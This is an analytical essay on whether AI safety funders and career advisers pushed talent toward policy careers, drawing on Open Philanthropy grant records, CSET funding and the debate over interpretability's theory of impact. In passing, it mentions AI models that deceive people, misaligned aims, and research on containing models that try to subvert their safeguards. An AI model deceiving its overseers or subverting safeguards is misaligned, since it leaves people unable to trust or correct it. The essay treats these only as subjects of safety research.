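# Did funders and career advisers push AI safety talent toward policy careers?

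## The claim and its rivals

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People in the field disagree about what it includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any research project that aims to prevent or reduce such harm, and argue that it fits poorly with how AI safety researchers and organizations think and talk. A definition that broad covers jobs as different as running experiments on models and working on rules for companies and governments.

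Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes the aim as making these systems more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Open Philanthropy's 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses the term in much the same way and explicitly includes institutions other than governments, so a company's own rules count.

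Some work is both technical and policy-related. Technical AI governance is technical work done to inform or enforce policy, such as building a test of dangerous capabilities for a regulator. Even ordinary safety research can have a policy purpose. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question session with staff, a technical grantmaker estimated that well over half the value of that year's projects would come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and from demonstrations of misalignment, meaning AI systems with aims their developers did not intend. Such evidence can inform policy as well as engineering. A funder can therefore favor policy as a way to reduce risk while paying only technical researchers and without causing anyone to change careers.

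Funding, advice and jobs in AI governance grew quickly between 2017 and 2025. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in those years. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its 2025 giving at about $400 million, more than six times Longview Philanthropy's. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recount that it began its AI safety work in 2015, when they saw few obvious ways to improve outcomes. It funded academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees wide latitude.

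80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and has focused since 2025 on risks from advanced AI. It measures its effect partly by counting "plan changes", people who report changing their career plans because of its advice. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) recommends policy careers to suitable Americans but acknowledges a significant chance that such a career will have little social impact. It publishes a separate guide to technical safety research.

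The funder and the adviser are not independent. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the funder's staff. In 2020, Open Philanthropy listed support for advice on AI policy careers among the ways it built the governance field. If both favor the same path, their agreement counts for less than two separate judgments would.

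A theory of impact, also called a theory of change, is a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to a reduction in risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe foundations and government agencies outside AI that increasingly require similar justification, in the form of logic models, cost-effectiveness analysis or controlled trials. Funders of work on extreme AI risk have little to measure in a trial, because the catastrophes have not happened and extinction could happen only once. They use indirect indicators instead, which often rest on prior views about what makes a catastrophe more or less likely. They therefore have to judge work partly by whether its chain of steps is plausible, where funders in a field such as public health could use measured results.

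### The four links

According to the impact-story explanation, governance grew because its theory of impact was easier to state, and so easier to fund and recommend. In one hypothetical proposal, a policy analyst wants to help draft a law requiring companies to test, before release, whether their AI models can help people make bioweapons. The path to reducing risk is short, since the law forces the test, the test exposes the dangerous model, and the company holds it back. In a second hypothetical proposal, a technical researcher wants to study how a small language model represents true and false statements. To argue that this would reduce risk, she has to assume that her finding carries over to larger models, that someone turns it into a lie detector, that companies adopt the detector, and that it still works on systems nobody has built yet.

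The full explanation needs four things to be true:

1. Governance work has an easier theory of impact than technical research has.
2. Funders and career advisers reward work for having one.
3. Their money and advice therefore tilt toward governance.
4. People who would have done technical research choose policy careers instead.

Nobody appears to have argued all four in print, so the explanation is a hypothesis to test rather than a position with known defenders. Campos and Schiff come nearest. They write that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the movement turned much of its attention from technical research to policy and governance, and that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants there. But they connect the turn with public and political attention to AI, and do not say that governance had the better story. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists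 career advising among the mechanisms that spread the field's ideas, but does not claim that the advice favored policy. The most direct remark on funders' influence over stories comes from a lawyer, in a reader's comment at Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The lawyer wrote that, in their experience, people build theories of impact to fit the logic of a specific funder. This is one person's impression of how the stories are shaped, and it does not compare policy with technical work.

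Several writers make nearly the opposite complaint. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of recent posts and documents on hiring, finds that the infrastructure for bringing people into policy is less robust than that for technical research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the field gives research more status than advocacy, and counts about 3.6 researchers for each advocate in US AI safety. The opposing complaints can both be right if governance money went mainly to policy research and little went to lobbying or public campaigns. Still, both pieces give some reason to doubt that policy had the easier time.

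The claim that governance has the easier story is also ambiguous, because a story can be easy to state but hard to believe. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's governance grants, wrote in the 2020 account that it was difficult to know which goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from doubt about reaching it, is called sign uncertainty. Muehlhauser had met it more often in governance than in grants for technical alignment research. The invented testing law above is open to the same doubt. The impact-story explanation therefore requires funders and advisers to respond more to how easily an applicant can tell the story than to how plausible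 it is. That is possible, and perhaps more likely for a student reading a career guide than for a grantmaker with a month to investigate.

Technical researchers can also explain briefly how their work could make AI safer. In the 2023 question session, a new member of Open Philanthropy's technical team summarized the familiar explanation in two steps: a researcher finds a technique that makes an AI system pursue human values, and AI companies adopt it. That explanation is no longer than the case for a law. If technical work is at a disadvantage, it must be because a particular experiment is hard to connect to that explanation.

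### Growth, share and diversion

Governance can grow rapidly without the field tilting toward it. Suppose a field has 80 technical researchers and 20 governance staff, and some years later has 400 and 100. Governance has grown fivefold, but its share is still 20%. The share rises only if governance grows proportionally faster than technical work. Growth from a small base also looks dramatic. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of dated events and grants, reports that governance money rose about 46-fold between 2018 and 2023 but was still below the sum for technical safety at the end of that period.

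A rising governance share would not establish diversion either. Suppose the same invented field grew to 300 technical researchers and 200 governance staff. The governance share would have doubled to 40%, while the number of technical researchers would have nearly quadrupled. If the new governance staff came from law schools, congressional offices and the civil service, technical research may have lost nobody. Funders and advisers would have brought new people into the field rather than moving people within it.

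Whether funders and advisers moved anyone depends on what would have happened without the grant, the advice or the fellowship. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who receives a grant. The grant's impact is the difference between what happens to her line of research with the money and what would have happened had she not pursued it, and other teams might have reached the same results anyway. The same reasoning applies to careers. A political science graduate who takes a policy fellowship was probably never going to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A doctoral student in machine learning might have, but she counts as a loss to technical safety only if she would otherwise have done safety research rather than, for example, joined a product team at a technology company.

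The turn toward AI by 80,000 Hours, which is part of the effective altruism (EA) movement, raises the same problem. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* criticizes the new focus and describes a retreat split almost entirely between technical AI safety and AI policy. An adviser that moves readers from global poverty to AI can increase the number of people entering both fields.

### What each explanation predicts

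If the impact-story explanation is right, governance's share of grants, recommendations and jobs should have been rising before 2023, when governments had not yet paid much attention to AI risk. Funders should also have rejected technical proposals because they could not see how the work would reduce risk, and accepted governance proposals whose effect on risk was easier to see. The second prediction is a better test, since a rising share has many possible causes, but it is harder to check because funders rarely publish the applications they reject or their reasons.

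The rival explanation with the simplest timeline is that policy jobs multiplied because government officials suddenly wanted advice and had posts to fill. Campos and Schiff list the events of 2023 that followed ChatGPT: an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google over his fears about the technology, and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. If this explanation is right, there should be modest growth before 2023, a sharp break that year, and a decline in the United States after the administration changed in January 2025. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, uses the Paris summit of early 2025 to show how far interest had fallen. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not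 come to talk about AI safety.

The names of government bodies are weak evidence of that decline. *A genealogy of AI safety* records that the US AI Safety Institute dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, but its British counterpart did too, and a new name need not mean fewer staff. Government demand also doesn't always favor governance careers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions that researchers at the British institute now do technical safety research on containing AI models that try to subvert their safeguards.

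A break in 2023 would not by itself refute the impact-story explanation. The weakest step in many governance proposals had been the assumption that a government would act, and that became easier to believe once governments began to act. The story therefore became more convincing as demand rose. A reversal in 2025 would not refute the explanation either, since a policy proposal becomes much less convincing when the officials it depends on lose interest. The two explanations can be distinguished in the years before 2023, when a clear story would have had to attract money without much help from politicians.

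A third possibility is that people changed their views of the risk. Someone who concludes that technical researchers will not solve the problem in time has a reason to turn to policy whatever funders think. Campos and Schiff describe one part of the movement that holds this view and wants to pause advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight. If this explanation is right, organizations and people under no pressure from funders should also have moved toward policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, may be an example. In 2024 it gave up its focus on technical research for communications and policy. Employees of AI companies are another useful group to examine, because their salaries do not depend on philanthropists. *Akash's Shortform* urges these employees, many of them technical researchers, to think seriously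 about leaving for government work, because governments remain undecided and a well-informed person could matter there. It cites no funder's preference. The advice does contain a theory of impact, though, so an argument about impact can send people into policy without any money behind it. The two explanations differ in who had to be persuaded.

The last rival explanation is that Open Philanthropy had too few staff who could judge technical proposals. In the 2023 question session, it said that the people who had led its technical alignment grants had left for more direct work. Ajeya Cotra took over the work in late 2022, and the organization had found it hard to recruit technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research. If this was the constraint, technical grants should fall or stall after technical grantmakers leave and rise some months after new ones arrive. The governance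 share could then rise for a while even if nobody preferred governance.

A staff shortage would have shifted the share of grants toward policy only if it was worse on the technical side. The governance team was short of people too, and still was in 2026, when Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026), appealed for more in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Applications should also fail differently under the two explanations. Under the impact-story explanation, a reviewer reads the technical proposal and finds the path to lower risk unclear, whereas under a staff shortage the proposal waits in a queue, or the researcher never finds an open call. In 2025 Coefficient Giving conceded a third kind of failure, which was that it had been slow to act on its own view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. That admission supports the claim that technical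 research got less money than it should have, but it doesn't show whether the cause was staffing, caution or a preference for clearer stories.

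## What funders and their critics said about impact

Open Philanthropy's first detailed description of its AI governance grants, in 2020, opened with the story of the Nunn-Lugar Act, which helped former Soviet states decommission their nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 of these weapons when it began to break up in 1991, and American officials feared that some would reach terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, and Ash Carter and his co-authors took its findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Nunn later recalled that it took three to four weeks to build a consensus with other senators. By 2013, the Nunn-Lugar program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

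This is a very strong theory of impact. Foundations paid experts, who persuaded two senators to write a law that funded the removal of warheads, which inspectors could count. Technical AI safety researchers had no comparable success to cite in 2020, because the systems they were preparing for did not exist yet. A funder with this history in mind could well have found the case for policy work more convincing.

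The story is less useful as a guide to new grants. Hardly anyone doubted that fewer loose warheads would be a good thing. Carter also recalled that the senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme, so it is hard to tell how much the foundations' money added. Muehlhauser offered the case only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve. He did not suggest that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons, or that arms control for AI was urgent.

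### What sign uncertainty does to a grant

Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI, because his expectations about their effects kept changing. He had doubts about regulation and was also unsure whether faster AI development would help. It might make politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

A worked example in the notes to Open Philanthropy's 2020 account shows how the risk of harm can reduce a grant's expected value. If a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is (0.4 × 100) −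 (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, even though it is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

By the same arithmetic, a technical research project that could do no harm would need only a 20% chance of producing the 100 units to match the second grant. Open Philanthropy practices "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Such a funder can accept a technical researcher's long chain of assumptions more easily than a policy that might backfire, because a false assumption in the research would only waste the grant.

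Muehlhauser's admission that his own program lacked clear goals counts heavily against the claim that governance work was easier to justify, at least to this funder in 2020. The admission is credible because he had little to gain by making it. His remark that he encountered sign uncertainty more often in governance grants than in technical ones is weaker evidence. It rests on his own experience, and because he ran the governance side, he presumably knew the doubts about it better. He also said that technical grants could carry some sign uncertainty.

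Open Philanthropy made grants despite these doubts. It paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for scholarships and career advice, and for training and advice for governments and companies. It also supported the few goals it had come to believe were worth pursuing. One was developing better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, which is largely a technical problem.

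The funder required a theory of impact, but the grantmaker could supply it instead of the applicant. Muehlhauser was willing to fund people with no interest in transformative AI, his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He only had to be persuaded that their work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. This makes it less likely that governance applicants did well because they could clearly explain how their work would have an impact.

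### People instead of plans

In 2021 Muehlhauser named three obstacles to spending governance money as quickly as he wanted: the field lacked clear goals, too few people shared Open Philanthropy's concern with the long-term future, and it was hard to design useful research projects for people who did not share it. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, who disagreed on most questions, including whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. His examples of goals that did seem clearly worth pursuing included particular lines of alignment research.

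He took this into account in his advice to newcomers. Someone who does not know which policy to promote can still spend years earning credibility in government or at a large technology company, and so be in a position to help when important decisions are made. This is also a theory of impact, and it is easy to state because it needs no policy goal. But it is nearly impossible to test in advance, because it depends on the person still caring about AI risk, and judging it well, perhaps decades later.

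In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) made a fuller case for investing in people. Under what he called the product model, a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question, much as it might pay for research toward a vaccine. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes instead from the researchers' growing competence, their reputation and contacts, and the new people the work trains and brings into the field. He thought the written product mattered more in AI safety research but still accounted for less than half the value.

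Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any plan drafted many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, although its drafters would learn a great deal. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the actual attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, technical details of the bomb and the quirks of a handful of officials. Dafoe concluded that a field needs adaptable experts whom decision-makers already trust. This gives funders who accept it a deliberately vague reason to support governance.

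Dafoe also believed that researchers help sustain the product model because they have "grant incentives" to tell a compelling and concrete story about their work. Here he comes close to saying that funders reward a clear theory of impact. Yet he thought such stories described governance worse than any other field. He suspected that people worried about existential risk focused on superintelligence because it offers novel, concrete and direct ways for humans to lose power. That focus favors work on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build such a system.

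Dafoe also wanted governance researchers to study more diffuse risks. He compared these with the effects of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, though there was no single person to blame or stop. If concreteness attracts support, technical safety should have attracted more than governance. Dafoe was arguing for his own field, and Open Philanthropy had funded his work. He also thanked Muehlhauser for comments on the essay, so it is not an independent check on Muehlhauser's views.

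### Goals appear in 2023

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to try to get some of the clarity it lacked. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think knew the subject, and 107 responded. Open Philanthropy was therefore still paying to find out which governance goals were worth pursuing in the weeks before ChatGPT's release. The impact-story explanation holds only if governance already had a convincing impact story by the time of that release.

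Five months later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier doubts, wrote that much had changed, and listed policies he now favored. They included licenses for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests and a means of shutting down large computing clusters in an emergency. He did not explain what had changed his mind, but he mentioned that many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. Those requests came before the list, which fits a surge of outside demand better than it fits a funder attracted by an existing story about governance.

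Muehlhauser still warned that the policies could prove harmful on balance and that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use. A year earlier, he had weakly favored subsidies for American chip factories and public funding for AI research. He now weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner, though he thought further analysis could change his mind back. He thought even public funding for safety research could do more harm than good, since a loosely written program could advance AI capabilities faster than the methods for making them safe.

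People agreed more readily about particular practices. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and found overwhelming support for risk assessments before release, tests of dangerous capabilities, outside audits and restrictions on how customers use models. It is easier to agree that a company should test its models than to agree on a law requiring it. Because much of the testing is technical, the new agreement gave both policy staff and the engineers who build evaluations a better account of how their work could have an impact.

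Coefficient Giving still has no settled theory in the latest statement of its approach, where Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how different policies would affect the risks and benefits. They describe a strategy of "testing out different theories of change" and adapting to the results. They divide the work into three areas: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity of people and institutions to respond. Technical and policy work appear together throughout. Under safeguards, for example, they list methods for detecting bad behavior in models as well as safety standards and proposed laws.

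Berger and Oehlsen also demand impact from policy. They are typically skeptical of regulation that they do not expect to reduce the worst risks, and often consider rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. A proposal with a clear theory of impact on misleading advertisements, for example, could still fail to win this funder's support. They do not rank governance above technical research in the statement, although a funder could write such a balanced list and still spend unevenly.

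### Interpretability researchers had to explain themselves too

Technical researchers also faced questions about impact, so a preference for good stories could have hurt them. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk. He was an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. Some of the arguments concern what developers could do, such as inspecting a trained model for signs of deception before releasing it. Others concern policy, for example that regulators could write more effective rules if they had tools for auditing models, or that real examples of models that seem safe but deceive people could help the field agree to slow down.

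Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours. Technical researchers, at least in this line of work, evidently found it easier to state a theory of impact than to believe one. Nanda had a small discussion group rate the arguments, and the idea that interpretability speeds up other alignment research ranked first. Enabling regulation and helping developers trust one another ranked last. He cautioned that the ratings were off-the-cuff, and the group was too small to represent the field. Still, the low ratings for arguments that depend on governance are odd if those are the easy ones to believe.

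By mid-2023, an alignment workshop for AI researchers had included an exercise on the question of impact. In *Impact stories for model internals*, the session's organizer describes asking participants to think through what they hoped to achieve by studying the insides of models, and why. Many were already excited about the subject, so the exercise asked them to find a justification for work they wanted to do anyway.

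In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël criticized most of Nanda's list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. After he gave a talk on AI risk and interpretability, an audience member had asked what the point of the research was, and he found the question hard to answer. He argued that, in general, another method will probably do whatever a researcher wants to do with interpretability better. For example, he expected ordinary prompting to reveal whether a model deceives people sooner than analyzing its internals would.

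He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing the features inside it and looking for dangerous ones. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* points out that a part of a network that responds to pictures of guns might make the system dangerous, or might only allow it to recognize a dangerous object. He also questioned whether the research would do more good than harm, since a better understanding of models could help companies build more powerful ones. At the time, he found outreach the most convincing use of interpretability, because the subject gets people interested in AI safety.

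Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment under the post. He asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify the practical value of astronomy. He thought alignment researchers too often reason backward from the outcome they want instead of following lines of work that give useful feedback. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and thought it better to keep several possible benefits in mind than to plan around one fragile theory of change. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, argues that critics must show that the research brings no noticeable gain in safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, not just in a few.

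The dispute confirms that technical researchers faced a demand for a theory of impact, both from other researchers and from themselves, and that some resented it. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because neither side complained that a funder had rejected a proposal for lacking a good theory of impact. A weak theory of impact did not keep newcomers away from interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël thought too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical work, and Ngo agreed that people were probably giving it too much weight. Charbel-Raphaël later admitted that he scheduled interpretability early in his course because it drew students in. People seem to have entered the field out of curiosity when the impact argument would have sent them elsewhere.

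His own career, however, turned toward coordination and policy. In a later review of the post, he withdrew some of its claims, including much of the worry that interpretability could do harm, but still held that coordination should come first. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety and was proud to have changed direction. His move fits the impact-story explanation, which predicts that people with technical skills will turn to such work for the sake of impact. He appears to have persuaded himself, without a funder or career adviser.

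More recently, the argument has moved from stories to measurements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes a proposal that the field judge its progress by feedback from safety-relevant tasks. The worry is that researchers will keep whatever beats simpler methods on a metric and abandon work that produces understanding. Governance has no equivalent test of a researcher's work.

### The complaint that advocacy lost out

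Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, appealed for donations in 2025 after traditional donors declined to keep the organization going. The Center's theory of impact was to convince Congress directly to pass strong AI safety legislation. It gave itself 30 days to raise money, did not raise enough, and closed. Hiring mistakes had contributed to its troubles.

In its rejection letter, a rare look at a funder's reasons, Open Philanthropy praised the Center's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and judged its lobbying record too weak to make a compelling case. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organizations, US nonprofits that can lobby more freely but whose donors get less favorable tax treatment. Its objections concerned this group's ability to carry out the work and the use of scarce money, not how a law would lower risk.

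Beyond his own case, Green-Lowe argued that most governance money pays for academic-style papers, and that nobody can say who will read them, why those readers would act differently, or how that would prevent a catastrophe. If he was right, the governance work with the clearest theory of impact lost out to work with hardly any, which is the opposite of what the impact-story explanation predicts. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Dafoe offers a possible answer, that the value of papers lies mostly in the expertise and contacts built by writing them. But that value is hard to turn into a clear impact story.

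Training programs have drawn a similar complaint. By one rough count in 2025, the field had more than 20 full-time fellowships, and only three were for people who did not want to do research. That count includes governance research, so the shortage affects advocates, managers and communicators rather than future policy analysts or interpretability researchers. The two complaints don't show that technical work got more than its share at the expense of governance as a whole, but they make it harder to believe that funders simply followed the most direct route to legislation.

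Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants begin with whether the applicant's theory of change justifies the proposed activities. They then cover the applicant's track record, judgment and awareness of risks, as well as the project's cost-effectiveness and scale. The criteria are good evidence that a theory of change helps an applicant, but not that governance applicants have an advantage over technical ones, because Open Philanthropy uses them to compare governance proposals with each other.

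Green-Lowe wanted funders to score each criterion separately and publish the results. One grantmaker replied that groups would game explicit targets. For example, an advocacy group judged on its meetings with Congress might arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for work on catastrophic risks, told him that estimating cost-effectiveness accurately was so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgment. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that outsiders largely have to trust a funder's account of its priorities.

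Published accounts are most informative when a funder admits something awkward, as Muehlhauser did about his goals, but much less informative about a close decision between two applicants. Open Philanthropy noted in 2020 that its annual governance spending depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities arose, neither of which has much to do with the quality of an applicant's case. Rejection letters also have to be polite and may leave out the most important reason. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead reviewer scored each proposal from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold. Even with all the scores, a reader could not tell whether a technical proposal had lost points for an unclear path to impact, a weak applicant or a budget that was too high.

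## What the grant records show

Grants are a useful check on funders' stated priorities, but public records do not provide comparable governance and technical totals for every year from 2017 to 2025. The 2026 genealogy dataset, the source of the 46-fold rise, comes closest to a continuous series. In that dataset, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, mostly after 2021. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received about 43% of the combined total that year.

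Other totals for technical work cover only Open Philanthropy, and they disagree. In *New roles on my team*, a hiring post from October 2023, Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which uses the public grants database as of late 2024, counts $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023. Those sums leave out evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), so the full totals would be at least as high. The analyst spent a few hours on it, sorted most grants by name alone and warned of errors. Much of the gap probably arises because the analyst counted everything else except policy as technical, including forecasting and field-building (training, events and other ways to bring people into the field).

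*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) puts technical commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, but those figures also include security and field-building.

| Year | Governance grants in the genealogy dataset ($ million) | Awards to Georgetown's security center, CSET ($ million) | Technical grants, or a total that includes them ($ million) |
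|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | 43.2, of which 30 went to OpenAI |
| 2018 | 0.4 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 55.0 | – |
| 2020 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 46.9 | 81.7, probably including CSET |
| 2022 | 10.3 | – | about 25, or 62.1 on a wider definition without evaluations |
| 2023 | 18.4 | – | 24.6, or 43.4 on the wider definition without evaluations |
| 2024 | – | – | about 50, or 168 with security and field-building |
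| 2025 | – | – | 351 with security and field-building |

A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero. The totals for 2017 and 2021 also come from the genealogy dataset. Their label there is Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety, but elsewhere the dataset describes such totals as a donor's full budget for the year. The 2023 figures suggest that they are full budgets, because governance and technical grants that year add up to $43 million, close to the dataset's total of about $46 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety work.

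### The 46-fold rise

The multiple of 46 is $18.4 million divided by the 2018 figure of $0.4 million. The rise is 12-fold from 2020 and fivefold from 2021. Because the 2018 figure is so small, rounding affects the multiple, which would be 53 if the true figure was $350,000 and 41 if it was $450,000.

Counting grants avoids some of these problems. The list that Open Philanthropy published in 2020 has three grants devoted almost entirely to governance in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 and 14 in 2020. The jump came two years before ChatGPT, when governments were paying little attention to AI risk, as the impact-story explanation predicts. But the sums were small, with the 14 grants averaging little more than $100,000 if the dataset's $1.5 million for 2020 is right.

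Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a January 2019 recommendation of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank on security and new technologies. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. In August 2021, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, it recommended another $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET announced a $42 million increase, about $3 million more than the funder lists for what appears to be the same agreement, and put its total funding from 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

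The genealogy dataset's governance total for 2021 is $3.6 million, so its yearly series evidently excludes CSET, which received $46.9 million that year. The dataset does include the center's founding grant in its list of events.

Adding CSET can reverse the trend, depending on when its grants are counted. If each grant counts entirely in the year it was awarded, governance received about $50.5 million in 2021, or 62% of Open Philanthropy's $81.7 million, and its share fell to 43% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If CSET instead received the $55 million evenly from 2019 to 2023 and the $38.92 million evenly from 2022 to 2024, with the $8 million still counted in 2021, governance received $22.6 million in 2021 and $42.4 million in 2023, and its share rose from 42% to 63%.

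Neither result is a reliable estimate. Both assume that the $81.7 million includes CSET, and the second spreads CSET's grants over several years but does not do the same for multi-year technical grants. Still, by either method, governance accounted for at least two-fifths of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. This does not fit well with the claim that policy funding took off only when politicians became interested.

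The early funding supports the impact-story explanation only if CSET had a theory of impact that was easy to state. It had one in outline, since officials would face decisions about AI and good advice might improve them. But Open Philanthropy conceded that much would depend on details it could not foresee, that the center might be premature, and that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to early and harmful regulation. It had more confidence in the people. The director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy would have reconsidered its support if he had left.

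None of the seven colleagues it named alongside Matheny came from technical AI safety research. Most had worked in government, intelligence or academic cybersecurity research, and one, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy itself. At least initially, the largest governance grant does not seem to have taken anyone away from technical safety work.

The genealogy dataset leaves out some technical funding too. Its evaluation category contains only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, whereas Berger reports roughly $25 million in 2024 alone for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what AI agents can do. The dataset's individual Open Philanthropy grants add up to $176.8 million, while the annual totals come to $304.5 million. Field-building, which belongs in neither column, accounts for $326.1 million of the $680 million that the dataset assigns to a topic, though this includes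 government programs.

The gap between interpretability's grants and its output is weaker support for the impact-story explanation than it first appears. Interpretability, whose researchers had trouble explaining how it would reduce risk, received only $1.04 million in itemized grants, while the yearly number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Based on the field's average, that is about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict, while governance had fewer than predicted. But the itemized grants leave out interpretability research funded through broader grants or by AI companies, as well as the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The paper counts also leave out much of what governance staff write, because they often write briefings for officials and few of those appear on the preprint server the dataset uses.

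### Which column a grant belongs in

Even with a complete list of grants, someone would have to decide which were for governance. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list puts between 35% and 90% of that grant, or $10.5 million to $27 million, under governance. Muehlhauser described these percentages as guesses, with cutoffs chosen for convenience. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2017 totaled $43.2 million, so this grant alone could make governance's share as low as 24% or as high as 63%, not counting the smaller governance grants.

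The range is wide because of the grant's purpose. Most of OpenAI's work was technical research, but Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. A board seat counts as governance if the term covers a company's own rules, even when its holder uses it to ask for more technical research.

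OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response. A request for technical research funding thus turned into something closer to a governance grant, the kind of shift the impact-story explanation predicts. Open Philanthropy thought working closely with a leading developer was much more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting any particular line of research. But its reason was that it found planning more than ten years ahead very hard and wanted to be able to react to whatever happened, not that the partnership had a clearer theory of impact. Personal ties may also have made the partnership easier. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them.

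Grants for evaluations are also hard to classify in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counts $28 million in technical grants for that year, 68% of it (about $19 million) for evaluations and benchmarks. Much of that $19 million could be called technical AI governance, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without a way to test for them. Counting all of it as governance would leave only $9 million in technical grants. According to Berger, the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. Benchmarks used by both companies and governments could be counted as either technical or governance work.

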